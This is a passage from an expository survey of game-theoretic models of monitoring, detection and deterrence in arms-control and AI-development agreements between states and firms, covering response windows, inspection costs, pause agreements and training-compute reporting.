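All three terms must be large enough together to deter cheating. The signals must change when a player cheats, the player's future payoffs must change with the signals, and that change must come soon enough for the player to care. If any of these conditions fails, the right-hand side is close to zero and players behave almost as they would in a game played once.

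Suppose each country in the running example has its own meter with p = 0.50 and q = 0.05, and δ = 0.9. Under permanent restraint, V would be zero and nothing would deter cheating. To offset a gain of 0.7, payoffs must vary enough that the countries depart from mutual restraint in at least 0.6 percent of periods. If p were only 0.06, χ² would fall to 0.002, and each country could restrain in at most a fifth of periods. With the same poor meter but more patient countries (δ = 0.999), mutual restraint would be possible in up to about nine periods out of ten.

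If the countries shared an alarm this poor and answered it by racing, no amount of patience would sustain restraint.

Earlier limits of this kind grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), but this one grows only with the square root of that quantity. Moving from δ = 0.9 to δ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the strongest possible incentive by about three instead of ten. An agreement can make one month matter a great deal by making all future play depend on that month's reading, but every other month then matters less. Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain the tighter limit by averaging incentives over the whole game.

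Whether players can cooperate depends on the ratio of χ² to 1 − δ. If it is very small, cooperation is impossible. If it is very large, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than the one-shot equilibrium, provided that everyone sees the signals, each player has a separate signal, and no signal is too rare. The range between these cases is wide. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a prisoner's dilemma with very short periods, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, an average payoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of at least 2, while a ratio of about 340 is certainly enough. A treaty's designers can therefore use the theory to rule out hopeless monitoring, but not to determine exactly how much monitoring they need.

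Reporting more often doesn't help by itself either. If an inspectorate publishes four readings a month instead of one, and each contains a quarter of the information, χ² and 1 − δ both fall to about a quarter of their previous values, so their ratio stays the same. The benefit of frequent reports is that they allow an earlier response.

### Monitoring many players

A regulator may have to watch dozens of companies instead of two states. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, measure a monitoring system by its channel capacity, C*, which is the most that one period's signals can reveal about what everybody did. With N players, cooperation is impossible if

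(1 − δ)N / C*

is large. Information per player, C*/N, therefore has to keep up with the discount rate, 1 − δ. For a given level of patience, a group ten times as large needs about ten times as much information.

The result assumes that some independent noise affects each player's conduct. Without noise, a single public signal triggered by any violation could deter cheating in a group of any size, because each player would know that its own violation would trigger it. In a large group with noise, somebody almost always seems to have cheated, so one more violation hardly changes the signal.

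Random audits use information almost as efficiently as possible. If an inspectorate reveals each player's conduct with some fixed probability, patient players can cooperate with only slightly more information than the minimum needed for cooperation. The amount exceeds that minimum by a factor of the logarithm of N, the number of players, and this factor grows very slowly as players are added.

Punishing the whole group works much worse. Suppose 100 companies have agreed to a limit, and each company's meter gives a bad reading 5 percent of the time if the company complies and 50 percent if it cheats. A regulator that punishes everyone when at least ten readings are bad will punish a fully compliant industry 2.8 percent of the time. If one company cheats, this rises only to 4.3 percent. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if players rely on collective punishment, they need to be exponentially more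 patient as the group grows. They point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors sales and can fine individual members or impound their syrup, and members do not seem to fear a price war.

### When each side sees only its own alarm

Kandori's guarantee applies only to signals that both players see. Suppose instead that each country relies on its own intelligence service, with p = 0.50 and q = 0.05, and that the two services' errors are independent. Both countries follow grim trigger, each responding to its own alarms.

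In the first month, A's service raises an alarm. If A believes that B is following the agreement, A must conclude that the alarm is false. A also knows there is a 95 percent chance that B saw no alarm, and that B will probably restrain next month. By racing, A would gain about 0.7 immediately but raise the chance that B sees an alarm from 5 to 50 percent. If A is patient, it prefers to ignore the alarm. B can work this out, so it can cheat without fear of punishment.

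A public alarm avoids this problem, because A knows that B has seen it too and is about to race.

Hitoshi Matsushima (1991) proved a general negative result about this difficulty. If private signals are independent and players ignore past information that doesn't help them predict the rival's future play, they can only repeat the equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the running example means that both race.

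Researchers later found ways around the problem, though each has a drawback. Tadashi Sekiguchi (1997) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which private signals are nearly always right. His players begin by choosing at random between a trigger strategy and permanent racing. An alarm is then evidence that the rival may be racing, so a player has reason to act on it. In 2002, Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, built equilibria in which a player is indifferent between restraint and racing whatever the rival has seen. Players therefore don't have to guess what the other side knows, but they also have no positive reason to carry out a punishment, so these equilibria are a weak basis for threats between governments.

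The simplest remedy is for players to announce regularly what they have seen. Olivier Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, showed in 1998 that this lets patient players recover much of the folk theorem. Takuo Sugaya (2022) later proved that very patient players can do without announcements under general conditions, but only with very elaborate strategies.

The limit on precision also applies when signals are private. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it by imagining a neutral mediator who receives every signal and privately advises each player what to do, while the players see none of the signals. This mediator can sustain any outcome that the players could sustain if they saw the same signals themselves. Sharing information with every player is therefore not always the best way to use it. The limit is tighter if the mediator depends on the players' own reports, because a player who cheats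 can also lie about what it saw.

### When inspection exposes the inspected

Kandori's players can ignore any information they do not need, but a state that has learned where a rival keeps its missiles can hardly promise not to use that information. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that an inspection thorough enough to show that a state is complying may also show how to attack it.

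In their model, state A bargains with state B over a disputed issue, and B may secretly try to arm. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B has opened itself to inspection. There are no false alarms. To stop B from arming, A can offer a better settlement and withdraw it if it catches B cheating. Such a deal can deter B only if

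δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]D ≥ δλ(W − N) − k.

D is the total value the deal saves by avoiding arms spending or conflict, which is the most A can use to reward B. W is B's value once it has armed, and N is its value if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because A catches it or because its new weapons become known. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

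If satellites and spies already meet that minimum, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, B has to allow inspections, and what A learns must not be so useful that A would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal. This security requirement sets a maximum for τ. A deal is possible only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum.

Monitoring that is precise enough to make B comply can give A a reason to break the agreement. Using the payoffs from the running example, suppose that A inspects B, that δ is 0.5 and that a discovered violation starts a permanent race. B complies if the detection probability p is at least 0.47. Suppose also that what A learns from inspections would add 1.2p to its payoff in every later period of racing. If A broke the agreement, it would get 3.2 once and 1 + 1.2p in each period after that, so it complies as long as p is no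 higher than 0.67. Both sides therefore comply if p is between 0.47 and 0.67. If the information were worth 2p per period instead, A would break the agreement whenever p exceeded 0.40, so no level of inspection would make both sides comply.

Without this conflict, a deal would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect inspection, A would learn of any violation at once, so a violation would leave it no worse off than having no deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming if the deal held. This strong conclusion relies on the assumption that inspections cost almost nothing compared with arming and war.

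The model also implies that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove in an appendix that, without a deal, B stays closed even though A knows it is arming. B does this to protect itself against attack, not to hide its arming.

Iraq is their clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction, while also helping Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether accepting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime, and most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sensitive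 sites. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch from civilian to military use, so limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

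In two Cold War cases, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach an arms control agreement and later succeeded. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count missiles from space. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections of any missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned these missiles, became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. At one production site, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

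These comparisons support the theory better than a list of failures would, because the outcome changed when the monitoring changed. They do not show how often the problem is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure includes all arming in those periods, whatever caused it. Their claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds domestic politics to the explanation, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can lead rivals to reach an agreement. Monitoring is light if the rivals had previously relied on informal understandings and intensive if they had expected deception.

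New technology can help or hinder arms control. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes judging it by how much it lets a state see without the other's cooperation, how far the inspected state can control what inspectors learn, and how much easier it makes concealment. Technologies with civilian uses are especially hard to monitor, a problem Vaynman and Volpe examine in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A fermenter, for example, may be producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo is large and easy to recognise.

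In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses that comparison to place AI data centres somewhere in between. A large computing cluster is easy to find, but the records needed to check a training run could also reveal military work or a company's methods. Daley fears a vicious circle in which better analysis extracts more secrets from the same records, so the inspected state releases fewer of them, and the other side, now less certain, demands more access. Better monitoring could then make agreement harder. This is an argument by analogy, with no model or measurements to support it, and the INF sensor shows that good design can sometimes break the circle. Daley similarly proposes that monitoring separate proof of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side be able to check what inspectors collected.

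### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

Inspection may also reveal who is winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager ask whether this information makes a race safer in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety reduces the state's performance in the race by one unit.

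The effect of a lead depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. If state i's performance exceeds its rival's by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)).

At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. As m grows, even the smallest lead becomes certain to win. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster gives both states 0, and the loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. If η is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

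Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own (private knowledge), or both know both (public knowledge). Under public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

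The danger is easiest to see when any lead guarantees victory. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to its capability lead divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.9 or more, it chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the race has a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster. The race is never more dangerous when neither state knows its own capability than when each knows only its own, because a state that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks.

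Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with several historical races. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival had overtaken it, the United States sped up its own satellite programme. The examples fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, not to test it, and nobody can measure decisiveness in them directly.

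The model gives monitors of an arms agreement a reason to report whether each side has kept to the limit without publishing how close each is to a breakthrough. Withholding that information matters most when the rivals are nearly level and a small lead could decide the race.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also make restraint attractive by sharing what it knows. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a pact in which the leading state shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the lagging state stops its own research. The gap between them stays the same until the leader reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to doing the best they can without cooperation, which may mean an all-out race.

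When the leader shares its technology, it gains a guaranteed victory, and the laggard gets the technology without paying for research. Both also avoid accidents that the laggard's research might have caused. Sharing can work where cash payments fail because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. A laggard that takes money instead falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

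Whether the pact holds depends on the size of the gap. In one high-stakes example, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because the laggard would rather race when the lead is one, and the leader would rather stop sharing when it is three or more. In other cases, a large gap alone prevents a race because the laggard sees no point in racing.

Stafford and Trager then remove most of the monitoring. In one variation, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an accident happens. The pact can still hold if the breakthrough is likely to be far off, or if accidents are frequent or damaging, because the laggard then gains too little from secret research to justify the expense and the risk. In another variation, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. The pact can also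 hold here, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

A pact can reduce the need for precise monitoring by giving the weaker side something to lose. But in each variation only one side is unable to monitor the other, and the pact holds only for some payoff values. The two states also have to know roughly how far apart they are, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find this knowledge dangerous between close rivals.

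Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have. Several states insisted on the promise of civilian technology before accepting the treaty, which supports the idea that it was a bargain. Its effect on proliferation is harder to judge. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian assistance makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but also that joining the treaty makes it less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty also requires these states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it does not show that a pact can work without monitoring.

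### When being found out costs too little

Precise monitoring achieves little if detection has only minor consequences. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to AI supremacy that takes a set number of development rounds. Safe developers give up some payoff in every round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. They may also be found out in any round, in which case they lose that round's payoff.

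The players belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out an equilibrium. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

When supremacy is a long way off, the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Unsafe development then becomes rare if either the chance of being found out or the risk of a setback is high enough. If detection is unlikely, players who copy their rivals resist unsafe developers better than players who are always safe. If detection is likely, the always-safe players resist better, presumably because players who copy unsafe development can be found out too.

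In a short race, by contrast, if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, everyone is better off with safe development once the risk of a setback passes 33 percent. But developers choose it only once the risk passes 78 percent. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation between these two figures. They argue that regulation below 33 percent would reduce welfare by slowing useful innovation, though this conclusion depends on how the model values speed.

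Neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out. In one of their examples, the race takes 100 rounds, each round is worth at most 4 and the prize is worth 10,000. Unsafe development takes over at a 60 percent risk of a setback, even though unsafe developers have a 50 percent chance of being found out in every round. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so even if it were caught in every round, it would lose at most about 267.

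## What if a violation pays off before it can be answered?

A decisive lead can weaken the threat of a renewed race, much as the large final prize weakened the threat of detection in the model by Han and colleagues. Grim trigger works only if the rival's return to racing hurts the violator. If the violation gives A a lead that B can never close, A keeps getting 3.2 per period even after B responds. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, this is worth 32, compared with 25 for restraint and 12.2 for cheating against a rival that can still respond. Greater patience no longer makes restraint worthwhile, because A now gains the extra 0.7 in every period.

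Most violations take some time to become decisive. The response window is the time between the start of a secret violation and the point at which answering it no longer helps. Suppose that B detects and answers A's violation within this window with probability d. A then gets 3.2 for one period and 1.0 in each later period if B succeeds, and 3.2 in every period if B fails. Restraint is at least as good for A when

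d × δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R),

which is 0.32 with the running payoffs. If B is certain to respond in time, this is the condition for grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, d must be at least 35 percent.

A violation that B finds too late to answer counts as a missed one. An annual inspection that always detects secret projects is useless against one that starts the day after the inspectors leave and becomes decisive in six months.

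### An agreement with a deadline for detection

Gan's model of an AI pause centers on the response window. Country A leads country B in AI capability, and the two are considering a 36-month pause. Their payoffs are the same as in the running example.

Country A proposes a level of monitoring, m, which country B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, both countries race and each gets 1.0. If B accepts, each loses 27m up front. The two countries then decide at the same time whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, inspectors may discover its programme and announce it. If they announce it within the window, the other country can restart development, which gives both countries 1.0, or keep waiting, which gives it 0.6 and the violator 3.2. If no announcement comes in time, the payoffs are also 0.6 and 3.2. All payoffs come at the end, so the countries do not discount them.

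The monitoring level m is the rate at which inspectors find a secret programme, measured in findings per month. At m = 0.05, they need 20 months on average. The chance that they find nothing during a window of w months is exp(−mw), so the chance of timely detection is

1 − exp(−mw).

At m = 0.05, this is 45 percent for a 12-month window and 26 percent for a six-month one.

A country that advances in secret gets R if the inspectors find its programme in time and T if they do not. It prefers to comply when the average of the two is no more than C:

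exp(−mw) × T + [1 − exp(−mw)] × R ≤ C.

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a violation:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With the running payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383, so m must be at least 0.032 for a 12-month window. At that rate, inspectors take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but their 32 percent chance of finding it within 12 months is enough. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get in a race.

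Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056. An agreement is possible if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum needed for deterrence. The two are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring a violation costs more than the agreement is worth.

### Deterrence and prevention

Monitoring that deters a breakout may do little to stop one that is attempted anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

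The difference matters if a government's payoffs change or its rival has misjudged them. Suppose a new government values racing alone at 3.7 instead of 3.2. Under the same monitoring, a secret advance is worth 2.84 to it on average, compared with 2.5 for compliance. The cost of monitoring is the same either way. The government therefore tries to break out, and its rival has only a 32 percent chance of finding out in time.

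To keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level β, m must be at least ln(1/β) / w. For β = 10 percent and a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.19, six times the level needed for deterrence. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that the agreement adds to its payoff. Even if each country spent that whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51 percent of the time. The price of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 8 before the countries could afford the 10 percent standard.

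### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan derives A's time to respond from a model of how AI capability grows. B starts six months behind A and advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning what A has already discovered. If A stops, B takes about 12 months to catch up, and A has that long to respond. B needs more than six months because it has less and less left to learn from A. Diffusion provides 81 percent of B's progress at first and none by the time it catches up.

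During a pause that both countries respect, the capability gap stays the same, but both keep installing computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root, so the speed of research doubles every year. If B starts a secret programme later in the pause, it has more computing power to cover the same distance. The table shows how this affects the window and the monitoring the two countries need.

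| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that deters (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. Deterrence is still technically possible after that, but each country would get less from it than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would choose it.

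The size of A's lead is therefore a poor guide to A's safety. A treaty standard of detecting violations within a year would be adequate at the start of the pause. But if B broke out in month 12 and inspectors noticed ten months later, they would have met the standard even though B had caught up more than a month before they noticed. The treaty would need a standard that became stricter over time, or an earlier date for restarting development.

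The later months of a pause further reduce the risk of catastrophe. In simulations of the same model, that risk is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research reduces it to 27 percent, a 24-month pause to 7 percent and a 36-month pause to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than the best human experts also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause. Gan designed the model to test proposals such as Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years.

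The agreement might also fail before month 18.9. The model treats each review date separately, and compliance is worth 2.5 at each one because the pause is supposed to last. If both countries foresaw the agreement collapsing in month 19, compliance in month 18 would be worth less and breaking out would be more tempting. A known last round causes the same problem in a repeated game. Gan does not model repeated renewals, but notes that they could also make agreement easier because countries would have more future cooperation to lose.

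### What changes the date

Each row of the table changes one assumption and gives the last month in which the agreement can hold.

| Assumption changed | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
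| B matches A's safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring is half the price, the agreement lasts until the remaining pause is too short for B to catch up before A restarts on schedule. Any delay in restarting shortens the window, so if a government would need two months to restart its laboratories, the agreement is eight months shorter.

Matching safety research helps because it makes compliance more valuable. In the simulations, it reduces the risk left after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the running payoffs lowers the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspecting the safety research would add to the cost, but the agreement would still last longer than 18.9 months if the price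 of monitoring rose by less than 27 percent.

A can also lengthen the window by making it harder for B to catch up. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at A's laboratories, extends the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of B's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months. An agreement that also limited new computing power would address the cause of the shrinking window, but Gan takes the growth of computing power as given.

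### Rivals that are nearly equal

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. Suppose B is still six months behind but has as much computing power as A and relies entirely on its own research. It then catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could not begin at the original price, but it could at half that price, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

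If the two countries are equally capable, either one takes the lead as soon as it starts a secret programme. If any lead is decisive, the other country has no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. An agreement is possible only if it takes a large lead to be decisive. Gan measures a lead by how many months a programme would need to make that much progress, starting from scratch at full speed. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never works. It can last until month 5.7 if the decisive lead is nine months, month 12.4 if it is 12, and month 22.8 if it is 18.

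An agreement can also end sooner if the two countries expect unequal shares of strategic control after a race. The running payoffs assume equal shares. If A expected to get 55 percent, B's gain from the agreement would fall from 1.5 to 1.44, while its gain from a successful breakout would rise from 0.7 to 0.88. B would be more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8, or month 2.9 if A expected 60 percent.

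The main example also fixes B's time to respond to A at 12 months throughout the pause, even though A's computing power grows too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give A a decisive lead, B's time to respond shrinks faster than A's, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

The chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 40 percent in the running example's payoffs and 80 percent in the simulations. The threat to rejoin a race stops being credible at 53 percent, so at 80 percent A would keep waiting even if it discovered that B was advancing. B knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters B.

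Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months the risk has fallen enough for A to prefer restarting, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Something else would have to keep B from breaking out during the first six months, when a race is most dangerous for A and A has no believable way to respond.

Lower risk does not solve the problem either. If the simulations assume a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of 75 percent, when a single country develops at full speed, a two-sided race carries a 28 percent risk. A's threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. The agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

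### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Nobody has measured the payoffs or the price of monitoring in this model, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds whenever computing power for research grows during the pause and the capability gap does not grow.

The model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country and that both countries see every finding. Even rare errors would matter over a long pause. With a 1 percent chance of a false finding each month, the chance of at least one in 36 months would be about 30 percent.

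In the model, any timely finding also restores A's full position in the race, whether it comes in the first month of the window or the last. In practice, a government that learned of a secret programme a week before losing its lead would probably be worse off than one that learned of it at once.

A further assumption is that B wins a decisive advantage as soon as it passes A's frozen level of capability. In the simulations, B could break out at the start of the pause, overtake A while A waited for the full 36 months, and still lose the race to build AI better than the best human experts. B would have nothing left to learn from A, and its research would run at only about 13 percent of A's speed. A would restart on schedule and finish first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is decisive, for example because B could use it for a military or cyber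 attack. If only the first to finish gains an advantage, A has much less to fear from a breakout.

The rate at which inspectors would find a secret programme is also uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that monitors could not fully rule out hidden sites with computing power equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, although the larger sites would be difficult to conceal. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. By its estimate, further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

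Even if all the assumptions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, a country that pauses while its rival races gets an average payoff of 0.73 before paying for monitoring, compared with 1.0 if it races from the start.

### When early detection only improves the odds

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on devices that would prove how AI chips are used, models the same problem without a fixed deadline. The first country to break an agreement starts a race and wins it with probability P. P is close to 50 percent if the other country detects the violation immediately, and it rises the later the violation is detected.

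Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of winning the race at W. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability K. Neither country gains by breaking the agreement if

W × (1 − K) × P < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first violator's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think that chip-based verification could plausibly detect violations early enough to meet this condition. This limit depends heavily on how much the countries want to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be 33 percent to bring the limit back to about 75 percent.

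If K is above 1 − 1/W, cheating is not worthwhile even when victory is certain. The report gives this threshold as 1/W, which does not follow from its inequality. For W = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent, not 67 percent.

Aarne and Petrie assume that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which may make the agreement look more stable than it is. They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a nuclear war or lose control of AI, so racing is less risky than their formula implies. They also note that a violator with a long lead could give up part of it to develop AI more safely, an option their model does not allow.

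The running payoffs avoid the first of these problems, because a country that survives without strategic control still gets something. Suppose a violator ends up with either full control or none. If its rival never joins the race, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and the violator's average payoff is 3.2 × P, so it complies if P is below 78 percent. If the rival joins at once, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, and even certain victory is worth only 2.2, less than the 2.5 from restraint. Early detection can therefore deter a violation both by reducing the violator's chance of winning and by making the race more dangerous for both countries.

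Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips only report what they are doing. A country can easily break this kind of agreement, but its rival can respond quickly because nothing restricts the rival's own chips. In the second, chips block forbidden computations. Cheating is then harder, but a country that secretly found a way around the restrictions might gain a long lead while its rival's chips remained locked. They therefore expect reporting agreements to be more stable in most cases, although the race after a violation could be very sudden.

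### How long can progress stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a lead that is permanent but does not end the game. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. The firms can avoid this risk by keeping pace with safety, but each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release.

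A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but because both firms are now moving at full speed, the gap never closes. The rival's response still reduces the violator's profits. When the risk of disaster is moderate, this loss is enough to sustain restraint only if the delay before detection is below a certain limit.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that both firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. Safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and being ahead of safety carries the same annual risk of disaster however large the gap. The model's formula then implies that if this risk is below 5 percent a year, restraint fails however briefly firms can hide their progress. At 6 percent, restraint can hold if firms can hide their progress for no more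 than about ten months, and at 9 percent the limit is about six years. At 10 percent or more, restraint can hold however long firms can hide their progress, because a firm would not want to get ahead of safety even if its rival never responded.

High risk helps cooperation in this model because a firm that races alone bears all of it. In the running example, however, a second racer adds to the risk, so making a two-sided race more dangerous mainly weakens the victim's threat to respond. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model too, however long the delay. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

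News of restraint can also arrive too late. In *Racing to Ruin*, also from 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does. If they can see each other perfectly, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues. With a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

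Faster news rules out these endless races if each firm is sure the other is rational, but it also gives each a reason to let the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that this incentive to wait can do harm when a firm suspects its rival might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both firms may be willing to stop immediately when news is slow, because waiting for proof of the other's restraint would take too long. Somewhat faster news shortens the wait enough that stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium, and only much faster news makes it one again.

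## What does a self-reported training-compute figure tell a rival or a regulator?

In the models so far, an inspectorate either finds a violation or misses it. In a real agreement on AI, much of the evidence would start as unchecked figures that developers and governments report about themselves. Laws and treaty proposals mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

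### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to count. The first starts from the model. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text that the developer has split into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust the parameters to improve it (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so

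training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches on average, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

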